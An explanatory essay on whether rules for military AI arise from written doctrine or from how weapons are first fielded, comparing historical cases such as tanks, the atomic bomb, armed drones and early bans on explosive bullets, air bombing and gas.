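# Whether rules for using military AI are set by doctrine or by what is fielded first

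## What do doctrine, rules of engagement and usage norms mean, and what counts as coming first?

Armed forces can write rules for how troops may use a new weapon before issuing it, or they can issue it first and let the way troops use it become the standard, which staff officers and lawyers later put on paper. Military AI has reopened the question of which usually happens. The term covers everything from programs that sort drone video to weapons that pick their own targets.

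The order matters because a late rule has to change arrangements that already exist. By then, crews have trained on the weapon and formed habits around it, a ministry has signed contracts for more, and engineers have fixed in the design what the operator sees and how long the operator has to answer. Suppose a government wants a second person to approve every strike. It can add that requirement to the original specification in one sentence. After fielding, meaning after the force has issued the system to units for operational use, the same change requires a redesign, new posts and retraining, and the commanders who bear that burden have already found the weapon useful.

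Doctrine is a military's official written guidance on how its forces should fight, which it teaches and revises centrally. Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use weapons in a given operation. A usage norm is broader than either. It is a shared standard for acceptable use of a weapon, whether or not it is written down.

### The layers of rules, from treaty to software

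When a drone crew sees a truck behind enemy lines and thinks it is carrying ammunition, rules at six levels affect whether the crew fires.

| Layer | Who writes it | What it tells the drone crew |
|---|---|---|
| International law | States, by treaty and custom | The truck must be a military target, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive |
| National policy | The government or defence ministry | Whether software may propose or choose targets, and what part a person must play |
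| Doctrine | Central staffs | How to search a road, report a find and attack alongside other units |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and commanders | Whether this crew may attack trucks in this area today, and whose permission it needs |
| Unit procedures | The unit | What to check before launch, and what to do if the radio link drops |
| System settings | The manufacturer's engineers and the force's technicians | Where the drone will and will not release its weapon |

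*The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) adds procurement to the list. A defence contract can require testing, audit records or explainable outputs, and so bind the maker before any soldier uses the system.

International law moves slowest. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a few objectors can block an agreement. JURIST, in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), reported that the convention's review conference failed in November 2026 to agree on negotiating a binding treaty, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. Delegates instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text, and put off deciding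 whether it will be binding. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the United States had proposed a five-year period for discussing optional guidelines.

A government can adopt national policy without other governments' agreement. Australia's defence department, for example, published an AI policy in March 2026, and the Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomy in weapons in January 2023.

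The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), the manual for writing the doctrine that all the American services share, allows a nominal 300 days to revise a publication. The writing team gets 90 of those days, and about 120 are for circulating the draft, answering objections and, if necessary, voting on them. A narrower change takes 100 days, and urgent changes have a separate track. If a subject has no doctrine, staff can issue a "joint doctrine note" as a stopgap, but the manual says that such a note is not approved doctrine and carries no authority.

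Rules of engagement combine standing rules that change slowly with added measures that can change quickly. The American standing rules, which the defence secretary approves, took effect in June 2005 and were still current in 2020, according to *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the US Army's handbook for military lawyers. Commanders then add measures for a particular region or mission, and the chapter warns lawyers that the rules "may be quite fluid" in the first days of an operation. The rules can be stricter than the law requires. Leaders may withhold a weapon to avoid escalation or to influence world opinion, although no such restriction removes a commander's right to defend the unit. A single incident can also lead to revisions. After an Iraqi missile struck the American frigate *Stark* in May 1987, commanders in the Persian Gulf received revised rules clarifying their authority to protect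 their ships, according to a 1989 article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

Lower down, a unit can rewrite its own procedures between missions. The effort needed to change a system setting varies. A technician may be able to do it in a minute, but it may require a new contract if only the supplier has access to the software.

The same restriction can often be imposed at more than one level. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest that rules of engagement could confine an AI weapon to a defined area, or let it act only for a set time before a person checks in. A commander can issue that restriction as an order, which works if the crew obeys. An engineer can also write it into the software, making it a built-in limit, which is a restriction that the weapon's hardware or software enforces.

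Under the American standing rules of engagement, commanders may generally use any weapon available to them without asking first, unless someone has added a restriction. Certain weapons and tactics are off limits until the president, the defence secretary or the head of a major command approves them. A unit that receives a new drone before anyone has written a rule about it can therefore generally use it immediately, within the law of armed conflict and national policy.

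### Two meanings of "doctrine"

Whether doctrine or fielding came first can depend on what one means by doctrine. In the strict sense, doctrine is advice on fighting well. Holley (2004), a retired US Air Force general and historian, defines it in *Technology and Military Doctrine* as what a force officially approves for teaching about how to carry out a military objective, and stresses that it guides without binding. The American services take the same view. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Publications* page equates doctrine with "what works best" and leaves the final judgment to the commander. In wider debate, though, people also use the word for the things a force forbids itself to do.

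Almost by definition, advice on fighting well nearly always comes after the weapon. Holley describes doctrine as distilled from recorded experience of combat, manoeuvres and trials, and says its writers should extrapolate only where experience is unobtainable, as with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs' manual likewise bases doctrine on existing capabilities, though its 2025 edition allows chapters on emerging practices and possible future challenges. The lag can be long. Holley quotes the naval historian Alfred Thayer Mahan, who complained that tactics changed far too slowly after weapons did and blamed "the inertia of a conservative class". Theories of military innovation offer rival explanations.

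That alone does not show that weapons lead and rules follow, because limits do not need combat experience. A government can forbid a use of a weapon that nobody has built yet. So guidance and limits can arrive years apart, in either order. A drone unit might have a well-tested manual on attacking vehicles but no written rule on who must approve a target that software has picked. Australia has the reverse problem, according to a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion. The March policy requires that military AI be lawful, follow stated values and come with proportionate controls, but published doctrine does not yet cover what a commander should do when an AI system recommends a strike.

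### Autonomous weapons, decision support and alignment constraints

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The drone crew has used one if it launches a munition over a stretch of road and the munition finds the truck and dives on it on its own.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a human to approve or reject. It might mark a truck on a screen as a probable ammunition carrier and leave the crew to decide whether to strike. The same equipment can sometimes also attack without human approval. Persi Paoli and Afina describe rules of engagement that require a person to confirm every target in normal conditions, but allow a senior authority to lift that requirement in cases such as a drone swarm attacking a warship. Debates about human control concern how large the human role should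 be, and national policies differ on this.

A person's approval can also come to mean rather little without anyone changing the rules. The Cove article describes a hypothetical commander who receives a recommendation at 2:47 a.m. from a model supplied by an ally. The target is based on sixteen hours of surveillance by analysts the commander has never met. The system gives a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has ninety seconds to decide, including thirty for legal advice. The commander has no procedure for this and asks the legal officer whether the ally's standard or their own applies.

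The scene is an illustration by a writer who claims to have "been in the room", not a documented strike. The more important part of the article is its factual claim that Australian commanders deployed with allies work in practice to whatever standard the ally has built into the targeting tool. If this one writer's account is right, a usage norm has entered the Australian force through an ally's software, without Australia choosing it. Researchers call this a practice-based norm, a standard that arises from how systems are designed and operated rather than from public debate.

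An alignment constraint is a built-in limit specific to AI. Developers train a model, or engineer the software around it, so that its behaviour stays within the intentions of its principals, the people and institutions it is meant to serve. A targeting assistant trained never to propose a hospital as a target would have such a constraint. A geofence, which stops a drone at a line on the map, is also a built-in limit, but it doesn't need AI and checks only position.

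### Four dates for each weapon

To say which came first for a given weapon, one needs four dates:

1. **Fielding.** A force issues the weapon to units for operations, as distinct from trials.
2. **First use in combat.**
3. **First written rule of use.** Someone with authority over the users states when, where, against whom or with whose approval they may use this weapon. Law that covers all weapons does not count, and neither does a manual on tactics.
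4. **First rule shown to have changed behaviour.** There is evidence that forces held fire, withdrew the weapon or altered how they used it, and would not have done so otherwise.

An ex ante rule is one that a government adopts before the weapon exists or before forces have used it widely in battle. Weapons reviews are a borderline case. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol, such as Australia, to carry out these legal checks on new weapons. A review determines whether a force can lawfully use the weapon at all, so it supplies the third date only if the reviewers attach conditions of use.

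The third and fourth dates are often far apart because, according to Holley, issuing a text does not teach it to anyone. Soldiers also carry an unofficial doctrine of habit, tradition and whatever worked last time, which competes with the manual in the field. Holley was writing about tactics, but the mechanism is not specific to them. Other rules change nothing because they describe what forces were already doing, or because their wording would fit almost any conduct. Some require what the equipment cannot provide. For example, an order to check where a recommendation came from achieves little if the screen does not show its source.

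Secrecy makes both dates harder to establish. The US military classifies most of its standing rules of engagement, so the earliest public rule for a weapon may not be the earliest rule. Proof of changed behaviour tends to come from archives and investigations, often decades later. Recent weapons will therefore seem somewhat less regulated than they are, and the lack of a public rule doesn't always mean that there were no orders.

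The fielding date is harder to fix for an AI system than for a rifle, which stays the same after a force issues it. A supplier may retrain or replace the model inside a targeting system every few months. According to the Cove article, legal scholars are debating whether such a change requires a new weapons review. If it does, the system has more than one fielding date.

### Three positions

*Written rules lead.* The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, states this position in the title of a post on its law blog, *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026). In Geneva, most participating governments argued that states had not designed the existing laws of war for automated targeting. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, and the ICRC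 (2026) publicly expressed regret when the conference failed to start negotiations. Most of this is a claim about what ought to happen. Showing that written rules do lead would require cases where the third date came before the first or second and the rule then restrained a military that wanted the weapon. A count of supportive governments can't show that, especially when the United States and Russia are not among them.

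*Fielded capability leads.* On this view, use sets the standard and the texts mostly record it later. Some of the best evidence comes from people campaigning for a treaty. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for states to act by 2026. *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported their warning in August that the gap between technology and regulation had widened since. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that the weapons would probably spread while diplomats talked, because some are easy to buy or even to build. The campaigners and those who think capability leads both expect use to settle the matter if nobody writes a rule, but they disagree about whether a rule could prevent that. The weakness in this evidence is that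 it concerns treaties, which are the slowest rules to make. A commander can issue orders in a day, so the lack of a treaty is very little evidence of whether a particular drone crew had them.

*Existing rules already cover new weapons, so the contrast is overstated.* Russia argued in Geneva that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) already governs autonomous technologies. Persi Paoli and Afina make a narrower and more convincing case based on how armed forces work. Political leaders delegate authority to release a weapon down to the operator, with a procedure at every step, so somebody is already answerable for each use. The ICRC accepts part of this. Its legal adviser, Georgia Hinds, told NPR that the commander remains responsible for the lawful use of force. Hinds objects instead that an algorithm should not determine who lives and dies, however good the technology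 becomes.

But a person can be answerable for a decision and still not know how to make it. The commander in the Cove article knows that the law requires telling soldiers from civilians, weighing the harm to civilians and taking precautions, but has no settled way to apply those duties to a recommendation on a screen in ninety seconds. Persi Paoli and Afina themselves want militaries to revise their procedures and rules of engagement for AI, which suggests that they do not think the present set is enough. Still, the claim that existing rules are enough can be tested against history. If it is right, forces should handle a new weapon much as they handled the old ones from its first day in combat, and a dedicated rule should make little difference when it comes.

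## Which weapons were used before rules for them were written?

The tank, the atomic bomb and the armed drone all went into combat before anyone had settled how to use them. British officers argued for two years about how tanks worked best, but hardly anyone asked whether the army should be allowed to use them. The rules that came later for the bomb and the drone were about who could order a strike and against whom. The claim that existing rules cover new weapons therefore fits the tank fairly well but not the other two.

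### Tanks: early advice that settled little

Ernest Swinton, the British officer who raised the first tank crews, circulated notes on tactics in February 1916, when the army had one experimental machine. More papers followed, including one of 11 June, now on the Western Front Association's website as *Notes on Tactics for Tanks* (1916). On 16 August General Headquarters, which ran the British army in France, sent its own version to the generals who would command the first attack.

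Kennedy (2016), in *Tanks and Tank Warfare*, blames the early tanks' poor results partly on a "lack of doctrine". Ventham (2016), in *The evolution of British tactical and operational tank doctrine and training*, shows that this needs qualifying, because the generals had a fair amount of written doctrine a month before the battle, though it left much undecided. GHQ's August notes let them choose among four ways to use tanks: in a long line, in groups or pairs against chosen targets, singly for special jobs, or as mobile light artillery.

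On 15 September 1916, 36 of the 49 available tanks reached their starting points on the Somme. Some of the drivers had spent only an hour or two in a tank before leaving England. The army commander, Henry Rawlinson, spread the tanks out in twos and threes, which Swinton had warned against. Rawlinson also left lanes about 100 yards wide in the artillery barrage so that British shells would not hit the tanks. When several tanks broke down, the infantry behind them advanced along lanes that nobody had shelled.

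GHQ criticised the lanes in October 1916. In January 1917 J.F.C. Fuller, a staff officer new to the tank headquarters, recommended them again, perhaps unaware of the criticism. His first manual, which King's Collections lists as *Training notes on tank tactics* (1917), dates from February. GHQ withdrew it, apparently because senior gunners disliked the 48-hour bombardment it proposed, but the tank units kept using their copies. GHQ's first formal pamphlet, issued in May 1917, advised that tanks should rarely need to flatten wire that artillery could not cut, but clearing wire then became one of their main jobs.

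The British kept changing how they used tanks. In November 1917 they massed over 400 at Cambrai, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. A few months later, expecting a German offensive, commanders planned to hide single tanks in pits and drive them out at the attackers, which tank officers called the tactics of the "ferocious rabbits". In late May 1918 Guy Dawnay, a general at GHQ, wrote that the General Staff's views on tanks had "not solidified". GHQ issued a comprehensive manual in August 1918, 23 months after the first attack. Its compiler, Cuthbert Headlam, had told Fuller that he knew nothing about tanks, and was pleased to have produced "a work on a disputed subject to which no-one can find an objection". A text that nobody objects to after two years of argument has mostly endorsed what people were already doing. According to Ventham, the manual probably reached commanders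 too late to affect that month's battles.

The manual was prompted by a change of leadership at the War Office, not by a scandal or court decision. The new leaders arrived in early 1918, found no agreed policy on tanks and wanted one, partly to plan with the French and Americans for 1919. Harington, the new deputy chief of the General Staff, complained of getting the views of "cranks by every post".

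The dispute in London before the first tank attack was about timing. Ministers and the chief of the General Staff wondered whether the army should wait until it had more tanks, since it could surprise the Germans with them only once. Douglas Haig, the commander in France, said it would be folly not to use whatever was available. The closest thing to a rule of use was GHQ's order of 13 February 1918, which restricted tanks on the defensive to counter-attacks. Fuller had been pressing for raids, so the order probably changed what tank units did. But GHQ's reason was tactical, and a tank gunner had the same legal duties towards prisoners and civilians as any infantryman.

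Fuller's withdrawn note guided the tank units for about a year. Watts (1996), in *Doctrine, Technology, and War*, found that the American air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War similarly drew heavily on the ideas of two officers whose views the US Air Force had not adopted. Dating doctrine by its official publication therefore tends to place it too late.

### Nuclear weapons: control within days, policy within years

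On 25 July 1945, twelve days before the first atomic attack, General Thomas Handy, the acting army chief of staff, issued the first order to use an atomic bomb. He told the air force to drop it on one of four Japanese cities after about 3 August, and to drop more as they became ready. It makes more sense to treat this as an order for one operation than as a rule for using the weapon, although it stated where and when to bomb and so was literally a written rule that came first. It set no limit on the number of bombs, and officers in the Pacific moved the Nagasaki attack forward two days because of the weather forecast without going back to President Truman.

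A real restriction came on 10 August, four days after Hiroshima and one day after Nagasaki. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wrote on the memorandum that no one was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman had told the cabinet the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had also offered to surrender that morning, on one condition, which was itself a good reason to pause. The war ended before the bomb was ready, so it's impossible to know whether the order prevented a third attack.

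Truman and Congress then made the arrangement permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of all bomb material and let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952) quotes the provision. In July 1948 Truman refused the military's request for custody of the weapons. Nuclear weapons did not have physical locks until the 1960s.

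None of this established when the president should use the bomb. In May 1948 the army secretary asked for a government position on starting atomic warfare, according to a declassified account put online by ICAAD, a human rights group. The National Security Council responded with NSC 30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*. The online archive The President and the Bomb dates the paper to 10 September 1948 and describes it as one of the first formal attempts, perhaps the first, at a policy on use. The archive also links it to the Berlin airlift, and the crisis may have added urgency, but the process had already started, since the army secretary made his request a month before the Soviet blockade of Berlin. It wasn't a response to a Soviet bomb either, because the Soviet Union first tested one in August 1949.

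NSC 30 settled two things. The military must be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and must plan accordingly, and the president decides whether to use them. It deliberately left the rest open, including whether the United States would use the bomb at all, when, and in what circumstances. The council's staff gave reasons, which amount to a case against ex ante rules in general:

- Nobody can foresee the next war well enough. "A prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster."
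- If governments can't prevent a war, limits on particular weapons won't hold during it.
- Planners don't need a decision in advance, because they will prepare to use everything the country has.
- A debate would put a moral question to the American public before it understood what was at stake for its security.
- Any hint of hesitation might tempt the Soviet Union to attack, and would frighten western Europe.

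The first of these arguments is the most serious, and people still apply it to military AI. But it counts only against detailed rules. The same paper specified who decides, which the staff evidently thought was safe to settle in advance.

Officials did not give the paper much scrutiny. Butterworth, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs*, complained of having had only a few hours to comment. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, agreed with the paper and predicted that the American public might force a reluctant president to use the bomb rather than accept casualties that a shorter war could avoid.

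NSC 30 ratified existing practice without constraining Truman, who had kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself since August 1945. Later presidents loosened this control a little. In the late 1950s, Eisenhower approved advance instructions that let some commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach the president.

### The nuclear taboo and the deterrence objection

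No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a norm against using nuclear weapons explains much of this. She says the norm did not exist in 1945 and grew through the anti-nuclear movement, pressure from states without the bomb, and the discomfort of American officials.

Tannenwald's main evidence is a set of wars in which the United States faced an enemy without nuclear weapons and did not use its own. In November 1950, during the Korean War, Truman said at a press conference that the government was actively considering using the bomb. After an outcry, Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, complained in private about a taboo on nuclear weapons and wanted to get rid of it. Tannenwald finds that by the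 1991 Gulf War, senior officials hardly considered using them an option.

By contrast, an American national security paper that Eisenhower approved in October 1953 directed that, in a war, nuclear weapons would be "as available for use" as other munitions. If Tannenwald is right, the norm against using nuclear weapons grew in opposition to this written rule and prevailed over it. That norm isn't practice-based in the sense used here either, because public argument played such a large part in forming it.

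Deterrence could also explain why leaders did not use the bomb. On this account, they feared retaliation or a wider war, and morality was a minor consideration. This is convincing for any direct clash between Washington and Moscow after the mid-1950s. It is weaker for the Korean War, when the Soviet Union had few bombs and little ability to reach American cities, though it could have attacked American allies. It is weakest for Iraq in 1991, but there the bomb's limited military usefulness offers a third explanation. Colin Powell, then the top American officer, had staff study the nuclear option and learned that it would take a considerable number of small weapons to seriously damage one division dispersed in the desert. During the Korean War, officials also doubted that there were good targets and wanted to save the bombs for Europe.

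Surveys cast doubt on public support for the taboo. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. A majority approved of ending the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians, which is close to what Allen predicted in 1948. A survey about an imaginary war can't show what a president would do, and Tannenwald's argument rests more on officials than on voters. Still, the Dulles complaint seems hard to explain by deterrence alone, because an official who feared only Soviet retaliation would have had no reason to complain about a taboo. The norm probably exists and probably mattered in Korea, but the record can't show that it would hold if the bomb were clearly the best way to win.

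### Armed drones: eleven years of strikes before a general rule

The United States began arming its Predator surveillance drone in 2000. Lawyers first had to decide whether an armed Predator was a cruise missile, which a 1987 treaty with Moscow would have banned, and they concluded that it was not. Deciding whom the drone could kill was harder. American policy had forbidden assassination since the 1970s, and in July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel publicly condemned Israel's targeted killings of Palestinian militants as extrajudicial.

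Within days of the 11 September attacks, President Bush authorised the CIA to kill members of al-Qaeda. An American drone first fired a missile in combat on 7 October 2001, in Afghanistan. On 3 November 2002 a CIA drone killed six people in a car in Yemen, in the first known drone strike outside a conventional battlefield. Outside groups that tracked the strikes through press reports counted somewhat over 400 in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia by May 2013, most of them in Pakistan.

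On 22 May 2013 President Obama approved the Presidential Policy Guidance, a set of standards for strikes and raids outside "areas of active hostilities". Before killing someone, officials had to establish that:

- the target posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans
- capture was not feasible, and the local government could not or would not deal with the threat
- there was "near certainty" that the target was present
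- there was "near certainty" that no non-combatant would be injured or killed.

Lawyers and senior officials reviewed each proposed target. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the decision went to the president.

The guidance also covers raids by troops, but drones carried out nearly all the strikes it governed, and both critics and officials treated it as the drone rule. The CIA certainly had secret procedures earlier, so 2013 is only the date of the first known general rule.

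The New York Times reported in November 2012 that officials had hurried to write explicit rules for drone strikes before that month's presidential election, because they did not want to leave an undefined programme to Mitt Romney if Obama lost. Criticism was also growing in Congress and abroad. The public had only a summary of the rules until August 2016, when the government released a redacted text after the American Civil Liberties Union sued.

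Obama's guidance on drone strikes appears to have mainly formalized a tightening that was already under way. Strikes in Pakistan peaked at about 120 in 2010 and had fallen below 50 a year by 2012, so most of the decline came before the guidance. Obama also exempted the CIA's strikes in Pakistan from the imminent-threat standard, as The Wall Street Journal revealed in 2015. In December 2013 a drone hit a wedding procession in Yemen and killed 12 people, and Human Rights Watch questioned whether anyone had applied the new standards.

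Later changes are better evidence that such rules can bind. In October 2017, President Trump replaced the guidance with rules that dropped the imminent-threat standard and let commanders strike under general plans for each country, without White House review of each target. President Biden suspended those rules on taking office in January 2021 and required White House approval. American strikes in Somalia, which had been frequent, stopped for six months. Most American troops had just left Somalia, so there were fewer to defend, but the strikes stopped so abruptly that Biden's order very likely caused much of the pause. Biden's permanent rules, issued in October 2022, were close to Obama's.

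Trump rescinded them on 30 January 2025 and reinstated the 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The next month, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on strikes and widened the range of people commanders could target, CBS News reported in *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Senior officers could now attack without White House approval if the target was already officially designated a terrorist. An official told Air Force Times that commanders had found the old process too slow for targets who might soon move (*Trump eases restrictions on military airstrikes*, 2025). A White House spokesman blamed "Biden-era bureaucracy" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025).

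New America, a think tank that tracks the strikes, counted more than 100 in Somalia in 2025, up from about ten in 2024. From September 2025 the military also attacked suspected drug traffickers in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, whom the administration had designated as terrorists, which shows how much a rule based on designation depends on who does the designating. *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) examines reports of renewed drone strikes in Yemen that officials denied. The White House report on 2025 mentions only strikes on the Houthis, a different group from al Qaeda, in Yemen. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that the military had not accounted for dozens of that year's civilian victims.

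Every administration since 2001 has accepted that the United States may use drones to kill named people far from any battlefield, although a US ambassador had condemned similar killings by Israel. The rules that followed covered how sure officials must be before a strike and who must approve it. Use settled the larger question of whether such killings were allowed, though the September 11 attacks probably did more to settle it than the drone did.

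### The selection problem

Three cases can't show how often weapons come before rules, and these three are a biased sample. People remember weapons whose rules came late because the delay caused a scandal, a crisis or at least an argument. When air forces replaced propeller fighters with jets in the 1940s, the rules about whom pilots could shoot at stayed much the same, so there was nothing to write about. The tank would also be overlooked in discussions of rules if its tactics had been less interesting.

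The sample is also narrow. Two of the cases are American, and all three weapons entered combat during a war or within a month of a major attack, when governments were in a hurry. Governments did write early rules for air bombing, gas and submarines. A fairer test would list every weapon that one military fielded over, say, twenty years and find the four dates for each. Nobody seems to have done this, so the cases are better evidence of how rules come to be written late than of how often this happens.

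| | Tanks | Nuclear weapons | Armed drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fielding | August 1916 | Late July 1945 | Autumn 2001 |
| First use in combat | 15 September 1916 | 6 August 1945 | 7 October 2001 |
| First written rule of use | 13 February 1918, for tactical reasons only | 10 August 1945 (president's approval); 10 September 1948 (formal policy) | 22 May 2013, the first known general rule |
| Gap after first use | 17 months | 4 days; 3 years 1 month | 11 years 7 months |
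| First rule shown to have changed behaviour | February 1918, probably | Disputed; the unwritten taboo, in Korea, if Tannenwald is right | January 2021 is the clearest case |
| Trigger for the written rule | An expected German offensive | Truman's reluctance and Japan's surrender offer; in 1948, a request from the army secretary | The 2012 election |

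## When rules were written before a weapon spread, did they hold?

Governments wrote early rules for explosive bullets, bombing from the air, gas and blinding lasers, and they tried to restrict submarines between the world wars. Only the ban on blinding lasers has held more or less as written. Armies kept part of the rule on explosive bullets and dropped the rest. The first gas rule failed in 1915, but a stricter one followed. The rules on bombing and submarines failed in the first major war after they were written.

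The international relations scholars Sarah Percy and Neil Renic compare three of these cases in *A matter of time* (*International Affairs*, 2025). They looked for rules written in advance, found surprisingly few, and chose explosive bullets, air bombing and blinding lasers because these differ in period, type of weapon and reputation for success. That choice makes sense for studying how early rules work, but three hand-picked cases can't show how often such rules succeed. An Oxford University seminar notice describes a wider project by Renic that covers six cases, including rules made during and after a weapon's spread.

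Percy and Renic find that governments always weigh a weapon's usefulness against moral objections to it. With a new weapon, they have to guess at both. Campaigners have no victims to point to, so they compare the weapon with one that people already condemn. The article's main claim is that an early rule should be judged separately on whether it restrained anyone at the time and whether it helped later negotiators write a better rule.

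### Explosive and expanding bullets

In 1863 the Russian military developed a bullet for blowing up ammunition wagons. It exploded when it hit something hard, and an 1867 version also exploded on soft targets, including people. The Russian government did not want to use the new version or let another country profit from it, according to the page *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868* on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. Trobec (2026) adds in *Old Laws, New Bullets* that Russian diplomats feared an expensive arms race.

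In 1868, delegates from sixteen states met in St Petersburg and agreed to give up, in wars among themselves, any projectile under 400 grams that exploded or carried inflammable material. The weight limit roughly separated rifle ammunition from artillery ammunition. Nineteen states eventually joined. Percy and Renic write that Britain wanted the ban to cover only wars between members, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonies.

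British delegates also resisted anything broader, arguing that rules would hold back weapons development and that it was unwise to regulate what nobody could foresee. The American National Security Council's staff made much the same argument about the atomic bomb 80 years later.

It is a slight stretch to say this rule was written before the weapon spread, because armies already had exploding bullets, though few had used them much. Major Fosbery, a British officer, had been using them since 1863 to judge distances in steep mountains, and reported that they also had a "strong moral effect" on an enemy.

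Percy and Renic are too generous in saying the ban has gone mostly unchallenged. Trobec lists hand grenades, 40 mm grenades, 20 mm cannon shells and explosive heavy machine-gun rounds, all now commonplace and all contrary to the plain wording of the 1868 ban. Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reports that many experts consider the ban obsolete. (This Watts is an American law professor, not the author of the Gulf War study.) Draft rules from 1923 already allowed explosive rounds to be used by or against aircraft, and armies later fielded them against light armour. The surviving rule is only that armies should not use bullets designed to explode inside a person, which governments had little use for. Even on this point, the United States disputes the Red Cross's version of the rule.

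In 1874 Sweden tried to extend the ban to bullets that expand in the body and cause similar wounds. The proposal failed because most armies then fired soft lead, which expands, and harder bullets would have cost too much. Smokeless powder later removed that objection. It puts so much force on a bullet that the lead needs a hard metal jacket, and a fully jacketed bullet generally keeps its shape. By the 1890s armies were buying jacketed bullets so they could use the new powder, and Trobec argues that only this made a ban possible.

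Britain was the exception. Its soldiers complained that jacketed bullets went through attackers without stopping them, so in 1895 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a version that expanded. Switzerland and the Netherlands proposed a ban at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, objected that a "savage" would keep charging after two or three wounds and cut off his opponent's head. The conference adopted the ban over British and American opposition.

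Britain joined the ban on expanding bullets in 1907. The United States never has, but it has indicated that it would apply the ban in wars between states. Watts finds that armies have followed the ban fairly well, with likely exceptions for cases such as hostage rescues, where a bullet that stays in its target is safer for bystanders. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes using expanding bullets a war crime.

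Soldiers had fired expanding bullets for decades before the ban, so the bullet rule that held best was not really an early one. It probably held because most armies had already switched to other ammunition.

### Bombing from the air

The 1899 conference also banned dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. Delegates limited the ban to five years because they expected a more accurate, steerable balloon soon. Britain refused to ratify it. *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, dates China's ratification to November 1904, less than ten months before the ban expired on 4 September 1905. The ban probably stopped nobody, because nobody yet had an aircraft suitable for bombing.

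By the second Hague conference, in 1907, aircraft looked more promising. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join a renewed ban, and among the great powers only Britain and the United States ratified it, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Britain had changed sides because it worried that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. The renewed ban was to last until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so the ban is formally still in force.

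Delegates in 1907 also made a second, less noticed change, adding the words "by whatever means" to an existing rule against attacking undefended towns so that it would cover attacks from the air.

In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Ottoman forces in Libya, the first bombing from an aeroplane. Italy had not joined the renewed ban. By the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. A commission of jurists then drafted the 1923 Hague Rules of Air Warfare, which would have forbidden bombing meant to terrorise civilians, but no government ratified them. In the early 1930s the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but this also failed, partly because some governments thought a country could turn airliners into bombers.

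Governments pledged early in the Second World War to avoid bombing civilians, but later destroyed whole cities. They first agreed on detailed rules for air attacks on land targets in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, 78 years after the balloon ban and 54 years after the draft rules.

### Gas

The third of the 1899 weapons bans covered projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Such shells did not yet exist. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the naval historian and an American delegate, opposed the ban because nobody had yet shown the shells to be inhumane or needlessly cruel. The United States did not join it.

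The wording was easy to evade. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Germany could argue that it had fired no projectile. Both sides soon used gas shells too. Watts cites estimates that they fired as many as 66 million and affected more than a million soldiers. Watts also gives a more favorable reading, that the ban helps explain why both sides held back for a considerable part of the war. That's possible, but their armies also had little gas ready to use in 1914.

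In 1925 governments tried again with the Geneva Protocol, which banned using gas and bacteriological weapons but not making or storing them. France and other powers joined on condition that the ban would lapse against any enemy that broke it, which made it in effect a promise not to use gas first.

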